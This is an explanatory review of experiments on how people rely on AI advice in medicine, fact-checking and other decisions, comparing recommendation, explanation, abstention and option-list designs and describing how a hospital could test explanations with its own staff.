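In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used this measure in an experiment with 290 lay people, who saw 16 words and decided whether a particular theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but thresholds were lower among people who saw recommendations. Compared with people without AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower for those who saw one with an explanation. It was still 0.21 lower for people who could explore alternatives alongside the recommendation. For people who explored the evidence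 without a recommendation, the threshold differed by 0.09, which could be chance.

Benk and Miller conclude that hypothesis-driven support helps people keep an independent standard of evidence. The comparison with the group that saw only a recommendation is less certain than this suggests, since 0.09 and 0.19 are close together and each has a standard error of 0.06. A lower threshold also isn't always worse, especially when a missed diagnosis would do more harm than a false alarm. People without AI seem to have been reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations may have moved people towards a more neutral standard. The concern is that a recommendation could change a doctor's standard without her noticing, and that a hospital that measured only accuracy would miss the change.

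People who worked without a recommendation were also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

### Fact-checking with reasons on both sides

A language model can produce arguments for and against a claim even if nobody has calculated any weights. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 online workers, who each judged whether 20 difficult claims were true. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages about each claim. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

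People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. An ordinary explanation, which gave the model's verdict and its reasons, raised this to 74%. People were right 87% of the time when the explanation was right, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong. People who had no help with those same claims were right 49% of the time. Some said they found the explanations convincing because of the quoted passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

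Another group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This significantly reduced overreliance, but people who saw both sides were no more accurate than people who read the Wikipedia passages themselves. Those who read the passages were right 73% of the time overall and 54% of the time on claims the model had misjudged. Reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for an ordinary explanation. Each group had only 16 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the passages and the two-sided explanations.

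One of the two explanations must always argue for something false, and its argument can be poor. For example, only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, and the planet has more than 13 moons. The model argued that this was false because future missions had been proposed, and because Neptune's 14 moons contradict the claim that it has more than 13. A careful reader will reject this argument, so here it helps people find the truth. A more convincing false argument, such as a fluent objection from an AI devil's advocate, could mislead them.

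Original sources don't have this problem, because nobody wrote them to win the argument. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result for claims the AI was unsure about. Showing people search results and a list of evidence, without the AI's verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. None of the other forms of help did both.

### Treatment options for sepsis

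Physicians have responded differently when shown several options. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can dangerously lower blood pressure. For each patient, the physicians decided how much fluid to give or remove and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from.

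The AI found the 100 most similar patients in hospital records and compared death rates under each treatment. In a check on the records of 6,928 other patients, its choices were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' choices, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers chose six complex cases for the experiment because physicians most want help with such cases.

Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. They also treated one patient without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers counted the top-rated treatments as optimal.

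| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | – |

The physicians who saw one recommendation did best, although it was optimal only about a third of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues had instead expected the lists to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more of the reasoning to them.

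Only the difference between a single recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant. The odds of an optimal choice were about twice as high with the recommendation (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.39 to 3.12). The recommendation's 9-point advantage over no AI could be due to chance (p = 0.08), as could its advantage over options to consider (p = 0.14). The researchers had originally planned to compare the experts' ratings on their full seven-point scale. That analysis gave the same pattern, but the one significant difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

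#### Adapting poor advice

The physicians who saw a single recommendation often chose something close to it. For example, if the AI recommended no fluid and no vasopressor for a patient with very low blood pressure, a physician might agree about the fluid but start one vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues call a choice adjacent if it matches the recommendation on either fluid or vasopressors and is one step away on the other.

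When the recommendation was poor, physicians with AI chose an adjacent treatment 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for physicians without AI. When it was good, they did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for physicians without AI. The contrast between good and poor advice was statistically significant. Adapting poor advice also helped, because adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

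Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reassess the patient and then adjust the advice. One physician spent longer on the patient because it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them rethink a case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

But the same pattern could appear without any physician recognising that the advice was poor. Physicians working alone already tended to choose treatments close to the good recommendations and further from the poor ones. If everyone moved one step towards the AI, those who started next to a good recommendation would adopt it. Those who started further from a poor one would stop next to it, and would do well because the best treatment happened to lie in between. These explanations are hard to tell apart because there were only six cases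 and the researchers added the analysis after collecting the data.

The physicians accepted some of the poor advice. They chose exactly what the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

Physicians also relied too much on the lists. When the AI suggested poor options to consider, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without AI. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, physicians chose it 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%. A warning can therefore mislead people as much as a recommendation can, although it leaves every other option open.

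### Lists of diagnoses in radiology

Doctors often work from a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether such a list from an AI would help radiologists. In late 2025, they asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, to each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses rather than choosing from a set of answers.

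One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale. Spitzer and colleagues left all of GPT-4's mistakes in place.

The table shows how much each format changed radiologists' accuracy in percentage points compared with no AI. The last two columns show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI's first answer when the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong.

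| Format | AI's first answer right | Change in accuracy (95% interval) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 90% | 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 88% | 80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% | 30% |

Radiologists clearly did better with a step-by-step rationale than without AI, but the benefit of the list could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues think the rationales let radiologists check the AI's reasoning and catch its errors. Radiologists who saw a rationale did accept wrong answers less often than those who saw the list, but just as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation, so the rationale doesn't seem to have helped them spot these errors.

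#### Did the AI's own accuracy make the difference?

GPT-4's answers varied with the format. Its first answer was right in 16 of the 20 cases with a step-by-step rationale, 15 with a single diagnosis and 13 with a list. The rationale beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 percentage points, and its one extra right answer could account for up to 5 of them. Its three extra right answers over the list could account for all of its 9.7-point advantage there.

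Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists shown rationales still did significantly better than the other two AI groups. But the advantage disappeared when they included only cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy on those cases was 96% with the list, 94% with the rationale, 90% with the single diagnosis and 78% without AI. The researchers point out that the second check leaves out the cases on which the formats differed most, so it may hide a real benefit.

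The adjustment isn't conclusive either, because the formats went wrong on different cases and some mistakes are easier to accept than others. In one case, a woman had a tumour in an eye that had been blind for years, and cancer throughout her body. The step-by-step rationale correctly named melanoma of the eye. The list began with "metastatic carcinoma", a different kind of cancer that also spreads, and didn't mention melanoma. A radiologist could easily accept that answer because it fits much of the evidence. If the list made more plausible mistakes like this, radiologists would accept more of its errors even if the format had no effect on their judgment.

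The AI's accuracy therefore probably explains much of the difference, but it is unclear how much. A fairer experiment would give every group the same diagnosis for each case and change only how the AI presented it.

### Why do the results differ?

The sepsis researchers favour mental load as the explanation. Some physicians who saw options to consider were frustrated that the options contradicted each other, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid wrote that they would rather know what to do. A single recommendation is quick to read, which leaves more attention for the patient. One psychiatrist interviewed for *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an AI system that interprets data about psychiatric patients' sleep and activity, similarly said that a system that showed everything at once would probably go unread during an appointment.

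But the measurements offer little support for this explanation. The three kinds of sepsis advice got similar usability ratings. Kornowicz found no difference in reported mental load, even though people who saw evidence took longer. In the radiology experiment, the list and the step-by-step rationale were about the same length (roughly 209 and 189 words), so the amount of reading can't explain why one seemed to help more.

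The quality of the listed options fits the results better. People who estimated house prices could see evidence about low, medium and high prices, and fact-checkers saw arguments for "true" and "false", so the right answer was always among the options. But the physicians saw only the options that the AI had selected. GPT-4's list of five omitted the right diagnosis in four of the 20 cases. If physicians had always picked from the treatments that the sepsis AI listed as options to consider, they would have chosen an optimal one only 31% of the time.

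An incomplete list of options can make a professional's judgment worse. Spitzer and colleagues cite Fischhoff's research on fault trees (diagrams of the ways something can go wrong), which suggests that people tend to overlook what a list leaves out. A list of five options may seem more complete than a single suggestion, so a doctor may stop searching sooner. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also describes questions that most people answered correctly on their own but got wrong after seeing the AI's top two answers.

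Lists may work best where the possibilities are few and known in advance. A grant reviewer choosing between "fund", "revise" and "reject" can see the case for each. Doctors can't consider the arguments for every possible disease, and the AI's shortlist is least reliable for unusual illnesses, when they most need its help.

Control over the options may also matter. Neither experiment with physicians tested hypothesis-driven support as Miller describes it, because the physicians couldn't name their own treatment or diagnosis and ask for the evidence against it. The radiologists' list put the most likely diagnosis first, which made it a recommendation with four alternatives. These experiments are good evidence that adding options to a screen isn't enough, but they provide little evidence about a tool that responds to a doctor's own ideas.

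Two designs come closer to that. In *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues built a tool that lets a user upload a photograph of a skin lesion, select one of seven diagnoses, and see which features of the image count for and against that diagnosis. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proposes letting both the person and the AI add hypotheses and evidence, so a doctor could include a disease the AI had left out. No one has yet tested whether either design helps professionals reject wrong advice.

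One drawback of letting people choose what to examine is that they may decide not to bother, as more than a third of Kornowicz's participants did in at least one round. A doctor could also look only at the evidence for the diagnosis she already favours. Showing her the evidence against it first might prevent this, and would prompt the kind of testing that helped the trainee anaesthetists most.

A single recommendation may sometimes prompt the same testing. A sepsis physician who already has a plan and sees a different one has a reason to reassess the patient, whereas a list that includes her plan may just reassure her. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the recommendation first and letting physicians open further options. That would keep the screen simple, but physicians would still see the AI's answer before asking for evidence about their own plans.

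## What happens when information is left out?

Leaving something out of an AI's advice can make people think for themselves, but it can also mislead them. People learned more about nutrition when they saw an AI's reasons without its recommendation. But clinicians missed 42% of the treatments their patients needed when an AI withheld its prediction, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Designers make these omissions on purpose, but others happen by accident, such as when a model never receives an important fact, and the reader may not know that anything is missing.

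### Explanations without recommendations

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered three different questions about each fact, the first without help, the second with some kind of support, and the third without help to show whether they had learned the fact.

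In one version, the AI stated the fact but didn't recommend a meal. Participants had to notice which meal contained avocado and draw the conclusion themselves. Gajos and Mamykina tested this version and two more familiar ones in separate experiments. They scored improvement as a share of the improvement possible:

improvement = (later accuracy − first accuracy) ÷ (1 − first accuracy)

Someone who went from 60% to 76% gained 16 of a possible 40 points, which is a score of 0.4. The last column of the table shows how much the same people improved on facts where they had no AI support and were told only whether their answer was right.

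| AI support | People | Improvement with support | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards on facts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation alone | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of support helped people while they had it, but only the explanation alone clearly taught them anything. They learned about as much from it as from reading the same fact after answering. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same pattern.

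Each design had its own experiment, so the comparison between them is indirect. Arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation in one design and to the recommended answer in the others, which may have affected what people read. As with cognitive forcing, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more (0.39 versus 0.26 for the rest).

The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments can't show how people would respond to its mistakes. Hiding the AI's prediction did reduce overreliance in the earlier experiment on house prices. But a false explanation might do lasting harm, because someone who reads that a food is low in fat when it isn't has no recommendation to reject and may remember the false claim the next time.

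Hiding the recommendation also doesn't make the explanation neutral. Miller points out that the explanation still covers only the machine's decision. A doctor who reads that the lungs are well expanded and the mediastinum is central can easily guess that the hidden answer is "no collapsed lung".

### Partial explanations

With a partial explanation, the AI still makes a recommendation but gives only some of the reasons for it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments in which an AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. To take an invented example, a partial explanation for a path might give the lengths of some links and leave the person to find and add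 the rest.

People who saw partial explanations relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation. Full explanations worked even better, so leaving part of the explanation out seems to have hurt more than it helped.

This makes sense for tasks in which a full explanation lets people check the answer, like the highlighted path through a maze. If the AI has added up the links wrongly, a partial explanation may leave out the part that would have exposed the mistake. People who can't fill the gap may also reject a correct suggestion. Partial explanations might compare better where a full one, such as a rationale for rejecting a grant proposal, persuades people without proving anything. Path and spelling tasks can't show whether that's true, because people can verify the answers to both.

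### When the AI gives no answer

An AI can also abstain, which means that it withholds advice on some cases, usually those where it is likely to be wrong. The person then has to decide alone. Developers often estimate the benefit of abstaining with simulations that assume people will decide these cases as they would without AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each has its own standard treatment. The clinicians chose treatments for the first three patients without AI, then for the other six with an AI that rated how likely each cause was.

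The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all the AI's ratings or only some of them. Where a rating was withheld, the screen showed a message that the model "defers to you", next to its ratings for the other causes. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong rating. They also withheld a few right ones, about 11% of the total, because no real system could pick out its errors perfectly. The table covers only the treatment decisions for which the AI's rating was one of these right ratings.

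| | No AI | Rating shown | Rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the worse error for these patients.

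The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing rating as a sign that the AI had found nothing. Each clinician had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this, but may not have fully understood. Or the causes with visible ratings may have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the share of treatments missed was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. That comparison is only exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

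The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain some of the missed treatments. A group that worked without AI throughout would have ruled this out. Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt the simulations. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly conclude from their sepsis experiment that tests on past records can't show whether a tool will help, because how clinicians use the advice can make decisions better or worse.

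Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people from an online panel eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group received advice on every decision. The other saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions and was told that the AI advised only when its input was likely to help. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

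On those last decisions, the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted 53.3% of the advice if the AI had abstained earlier, and 38.2% if it hadn't. For everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied with how skilled people thought they were, but not clearly with their actual accuracy.

Abstention seems to have stopped the confident group from losing patience with the AI. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance of advice from an AI that always advised fell from 57% early on to 41% later. With the abstaining AI, it rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention spares confident people the effort of comparing every recommendation with their own opinion. The confident participants did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage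 points of the increase in acceptance.

The AI's advice was never wrong, so accepting more of it could do no harm. With an AI that makes mistakes, the same change could increase overreliance, particularly if people assume that an AI that sometimes abstains must be right when it does give advice.

### When a rationale leaves out what matters

In all these designs, people can see that something is missing, but a written rationale can look complete even when it leaves out something important. The AI that missed the collapsed lung didn't mention the thin line at the lung's edge, which was evidence against its answer. A rationale can also leave out uncertainty. A model that rates "no" at 55% and "yes" at 45% may still write a rationale as firm as one for an answer it rates at 99%. And a rationale can't mention facts the model never received, such as the patient's fall from a ladder.

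The doctor can find the line on the film and ask the patient about the fall, but she can't know the 45% figure unless the software displays it.

Adding sources may not help if readers take their presence as proof. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes physicians using CORA, a dermatology tool that cites evidence for its answers. It concludes that people can rely on a citation instead of using it to examine the answer. No group used the tool without citations, so it is unclear how much the citations affected the results. The paper proposes testing this by pairing right and wrong recommendations with sources that support them, contradict them or only cover the same topic. Sources that only cover the topic may be the most misleading, because a quick look won't show that they don't support the recommendation.

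### Reminding people what the AI can't see

Professionals often have information that the model lacks, but they may not realise the model lacks it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes teachers who compare an AI's report on a pupil with the pupil's body language and own account of the problem. Staff on child-abuse hotlines hear the caller, while the model has only administrative records. In interviews, these staff were unsure what information the model had and wanted the software to make this clearer.

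Holstein and colleagues tested a reminder of which facts a model lacks. They asked 664 people to estimate the prices of 24 houses and showed them eight facts about each house, along with a prediction from a model that had only five of those facts. Leaving out the number of bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the building's materials and finish reduced the model's accuracy from about 81% to 70%. One group got no reminder, one read at the start which facts the model lacked, and a third also saw those facts highlighted for every house. Everyone learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12.

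The constant reminder changed how people reached their estimates. Among those who saw it, people with more experience of looking at houses relied more on combining the model's prediction with the facts it lacked. One said they started from the prediction and adjusted it for the bathrooms and materials. Without the constant reminder, experienced participants were more inclined to rely on their own judgment, and one who had read only the initial notice ignored the predictions because they were "missing information".

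But the reminders didn't make estimates significantly more accurate. On average, people's estimates were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,500 without a reminder, $15,600 with the initial reminder and $20,200 with the constant one. Among less experienced people, the initial reminder on its own made estimates worse. They knew the model lacked some information but may not have known how much to adjust for it.

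There may have been little room for improvement, because people in every group learned to use the bathrooms and the material rating. This wasn't hard with only eight facts and regular feedback. A doctor with a long patient record and no feedback might benefit more from a reminder, but this experiment can't show that she would.

### Showing advice separately for each kind of data

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and blood tests, into one recommendation. This hides any disagreement between the sources. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the car-price experiment discussed earlier, also tested whether revealing that disagreement helps.

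The 240 participants, none of them car dealers or appraisers, decided whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75% of the cars. Everyone saw its overall verdict. Half also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications, such as age and mileage.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts added |
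|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, all cars | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong advice overridden, all cars | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice overridden, separate verdicts agree | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Wrong advice overridden, separate verdicts disagree | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The separate verdicts made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The harm came when the two verdicts on a car agreed, because people then corrected only a quarter of the AI's mistakes. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved almost exactly as they did without seeing them.

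It is often reasonable to find agreement reassuring. If two independent advisers are each right 75% of the time about a yes-or-no question, both are right 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and both are wrong 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). When they agree, they are right 90% of the time. But both verdicts on the cars came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The researchers had also chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants didn't know this and got no feedback that could have shown them.

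For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether people would use disagreement if it did predict errors. The researchers suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict instead of giving each side's reasons, but nobody has tested this yet.

### An example: the patient's own account

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A model processes his medical records, which show no previous blood clots, no recent operations and normal blood tests last month. It estimates a 2% chance of a clot in his lung. He has just told the doctor that his calf swelled up after a long flight, but nobody has added this to his records.

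If this complaint is ten times as common among such patients with a clot as among those without one (an invented figure), it raises the odds of a clot from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%. The model's 2% may be a good estimate based on the man's records alone, but it is far too low once his complaint is taken into account.

| Design | What the screen shows | What the doctor can infer |
|---|---|---|
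| Recommendation and explanation | "Low risk: no previous clots, no recent operations, normal blood tests" | The reasons are true, but she can't tell whether the model took the calf into account |
| Explanation alone | The same three facts, without "low risk" | She has to weigh them herself and may add the calf, or may take the list as complete |
| Partial explanation | "Low risk: no previous clots", with the other reasons left for her to find | She may search the record, which doesn't mention the calf |
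| Abstention | Probably "low risk" as usual, because the records give the model no reason for doubt | Nothing warns her that this case is unusual |
| Separate advice | "Medical history: low risk. Blood tests: low risk." | The agreement looks reassuring, but neither source includes what he said today |
| Reminder of what is missing | "Low risk, from records up to last month. Today's symptoms not included." | The calf is new information, so the risk is higher than the model's estimate |

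Only the reminder points her towards the missing fact, and she still has to work out how far to raise the estimate. Perhaps this is where the less experienced people in the house-price experiment went wrong. The software could also ask whether either leg is swollen, then recalculate. That question would help too if the man hadn't thought his calf worth mentioning, but the software can ask only about facts that its designers anticipated.

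Abstention is least suited to this problem. A system that abstains when it is uncertain can estimate its uncertainty only from the data it has, and here those data all support the same conclusion.

### Is it acceptable to withhold useful information from professionals?

The objection to withholding an AI's conclusion is strongest when the AI was right. A doctor is responsible for her decisions, and she could fairly complain if the hospital's software had detected a clot but hadn't shown her the finding, so that she would think for herself. The patient would have even more reason to complain, since he bears the risk and gains nothing from her improved skills. The sepsis experiment also supports the objection, because physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment most often.

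Wrong advice also harms patients, and withholding it can prevent some of that harm. Every screen leaves something out, so designers have to choose what to show. A doctor who keeps her skills will also treat later patients better, including on days when the software fails. There is still little evidence for this long-term benefit. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested short-term ways of improving reliance, often in single sessions. The nutrition experiments, for example, took about six minutes.

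Whether withholding information helps also depends on how well the system picks what to withhold. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians made the right decision 50% of the time when they saw mostly wrong ratings and 55% when the AI withheld them. If right ratings would have raised this to 80%, withholding a wrong rating would gain about 5 percentage points and withholding a right one would lose 25. Withholding would then help overall only if more than five in six of the withheld ratings were wrong. The researchers' system met that threshold because it had access to the true diagnoses, but a system in real use might not.

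What the software withholds also matters. Withholding the AI's opinion can support a doctor's independent judgment, because she still has the whole case in front of her. But hiding a test result or a warning about a drug interaction undermines her judgment by taking away evidence she needs. Some outputs fall in between, such as a mark on a scan, which is the AI's opinion but may also be the only reason anyone notices a small tumour.

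Professionals might reasonably accept an AI withholding advice if they know it does so and can see the advice on request. Wolczynski and colleagues regard explaining the policy as a basic requirement, because people may otherwise mistake missing advice for a fault. Asking staff which design they prefer isn't enough to choose one, because Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked least. Explaining the policy also doesn't remove every risk, since the clinicians who confirmed that they understood abstention still missed more treatments.

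For teaching, a hospital can avoid most of the conflict by withholding the software's recommendations on old cases with known outcomes. Doctors would get the practice, and no patient would miss a warning the software could have given.

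## How can an organisation test whether explanations help its own staff?

An organisation can give its staff old cases with known answers, include some that the AI gets wrong, and randomly decide who sees explanations. Published experiments are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because the same kind of explanation helps in one setting and does harm in another. A proper test needs more people than many departments employ, and a good result doesn't guarantee that staff will stay alert at work, where the AI makes fewer mistakes than in the test.

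### The procedure

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether to switch on the written rationales in its chest X-ray software. It could proceed as follows.

1. Choose real cases with known answers. The hospital picks old films for which a later scan settled the diagnosis, leaving out any that the participants have read before. A funding body has no such scan, so it would need independent experts to rate old proposals, and its test would measure agreement with those experts.
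2. Include enough wrong recommendations. Each doctor might read 20 films, with the AI wrong on five. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes a similar mix for chest X-rays, with 18 right recommendations and six wrong ones. Each block of eight films contained two wrong ones, so the errors didn't all come together.
3. Randomly assign doctors to no AI, recommendations alone, or recommendations with explanations. Both AI groups should see the same recommendation for each film, or the hospital may mistake a difference in the AI's accuracy for an effect of the explanations. The group without AI shows how many of the errors doctors would have made anyway.
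4. Record an answer before the advice and another after it, where possible. If the software normally shows its answer at once, the hospital should test it that way and compare the results with the group that has no AI, because answering first can change how people use advice.
5. Report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, and by experience.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images with AI support. Between their first and final answers, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and replaced 46 right ones with wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so an analysis of only the cases where the clinician and the AI first disagreed would have missed most of these new errors.

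Professors rejected the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it differed from their first diagnosis, and junior residents did so in 20%. The professors' final diagnosis was right in 11 of their 26 rejections, compared with 8 of 48 for the junior residents.

The hospital should record what doctors do as well as what they think of the advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they rarely changed their own ratings.

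### Which mistakes should the test include?

The best mistakes to use are ones the AI actually made, with the explanations it gave for them. A rationale that someone writes for an invented mistake may expose or hide the error in a way that the model's own would not. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) discusses both altered outputs and past mistakes as sources of errors. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers but may not resemble natural mistakes. Using past mistakes avoids this problem, but an organisation needs a stock of them.

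A test that uses obvious errors would overstate how well staff catch the AI's errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of errors when the AI's rating was four points off, but only 29% when it was two points off.

A test also needs a higher error rate than staff meet at work, or it would take too long. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 14.6% of 800 real reports contained an error, and the researchers deliberately used a higher rate in their test sets. They describe the results as a stress test, not a measure of everyday performance.

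People may also behave differently when errors are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a medical image labelling platform. Participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Mixed in with these were other images on which participants received feedback. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did.

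They were looking for rare cells, not an AI's rare errors, but doctors may react similarly. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of the test films, doctors may check it more carefully than they would at work. The test would then overstate how many errors they normally catch.

The hospital should tell both AI groups how often the AI is wrong in the test, so that they can reasonably decide how much to trust it. The result will apply to an AI that makes mistakes at that rate.

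### Why plant errors only in a simulation?

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of these unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

Some organisations plant errors in live work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that many countries require airports to project pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was fictitious, and a screener whose monthly results fall too low must retrain. A fictitious gun delays a traveller briefly at most, but a false "no pneumothorax" on a current patient's X-ray could get that patient sent home before anyone corrects it.

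The hospital should therefore use old cases on a system separate from its live records. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends this separation for tools that handle patient messages. The simulation can still be fairly realistic. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians interviewed virtual patients by voice and had to ask for the information they wanted.

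Planting errors can also involve deception. The American Psychological Association's rules, quoted in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, allow deception only if there is no feasible honest alternative. An honest alternative here is to tell staff that some recommendations will be wrong without saying which. The warning may make them more careful than usual, but *Honesty in Human Subject Research* points out that people cannot consent to a deception after it has happened. The hospital should still go through the wrong recommendations with everyone afterwards, so that nobody goes back to work believing a false explanation. It should also keep individual scores out of staff appraisals, or doctors will treat the test as an exam.

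The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says organisations can use "mystery shopping", deliberately giving reviewers misleading information. If they do this in live work, they must keep that information from affecting anyone's case. The guidance also expects them to log when staff override the AI and why. A log is safer than mystery shopping, but it can't show how many wrong recommendations staff accepted unless the right answers become known later.

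### How many people does the test need?

Say doctors accept 60% of wrong recommendations without explanations, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a fall to 45%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power), and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level). The number of decisions about wrong recommendations that each group needs is

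*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

This formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but a doctor who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept others. If each doctor sees five wrong recommendations and the correlation between one doctor's decisions is 0.2, the hospital has to multiply 170 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. Each group then needs 306 decisions, or 62 doctors, and the three groups together need 186 doctors.

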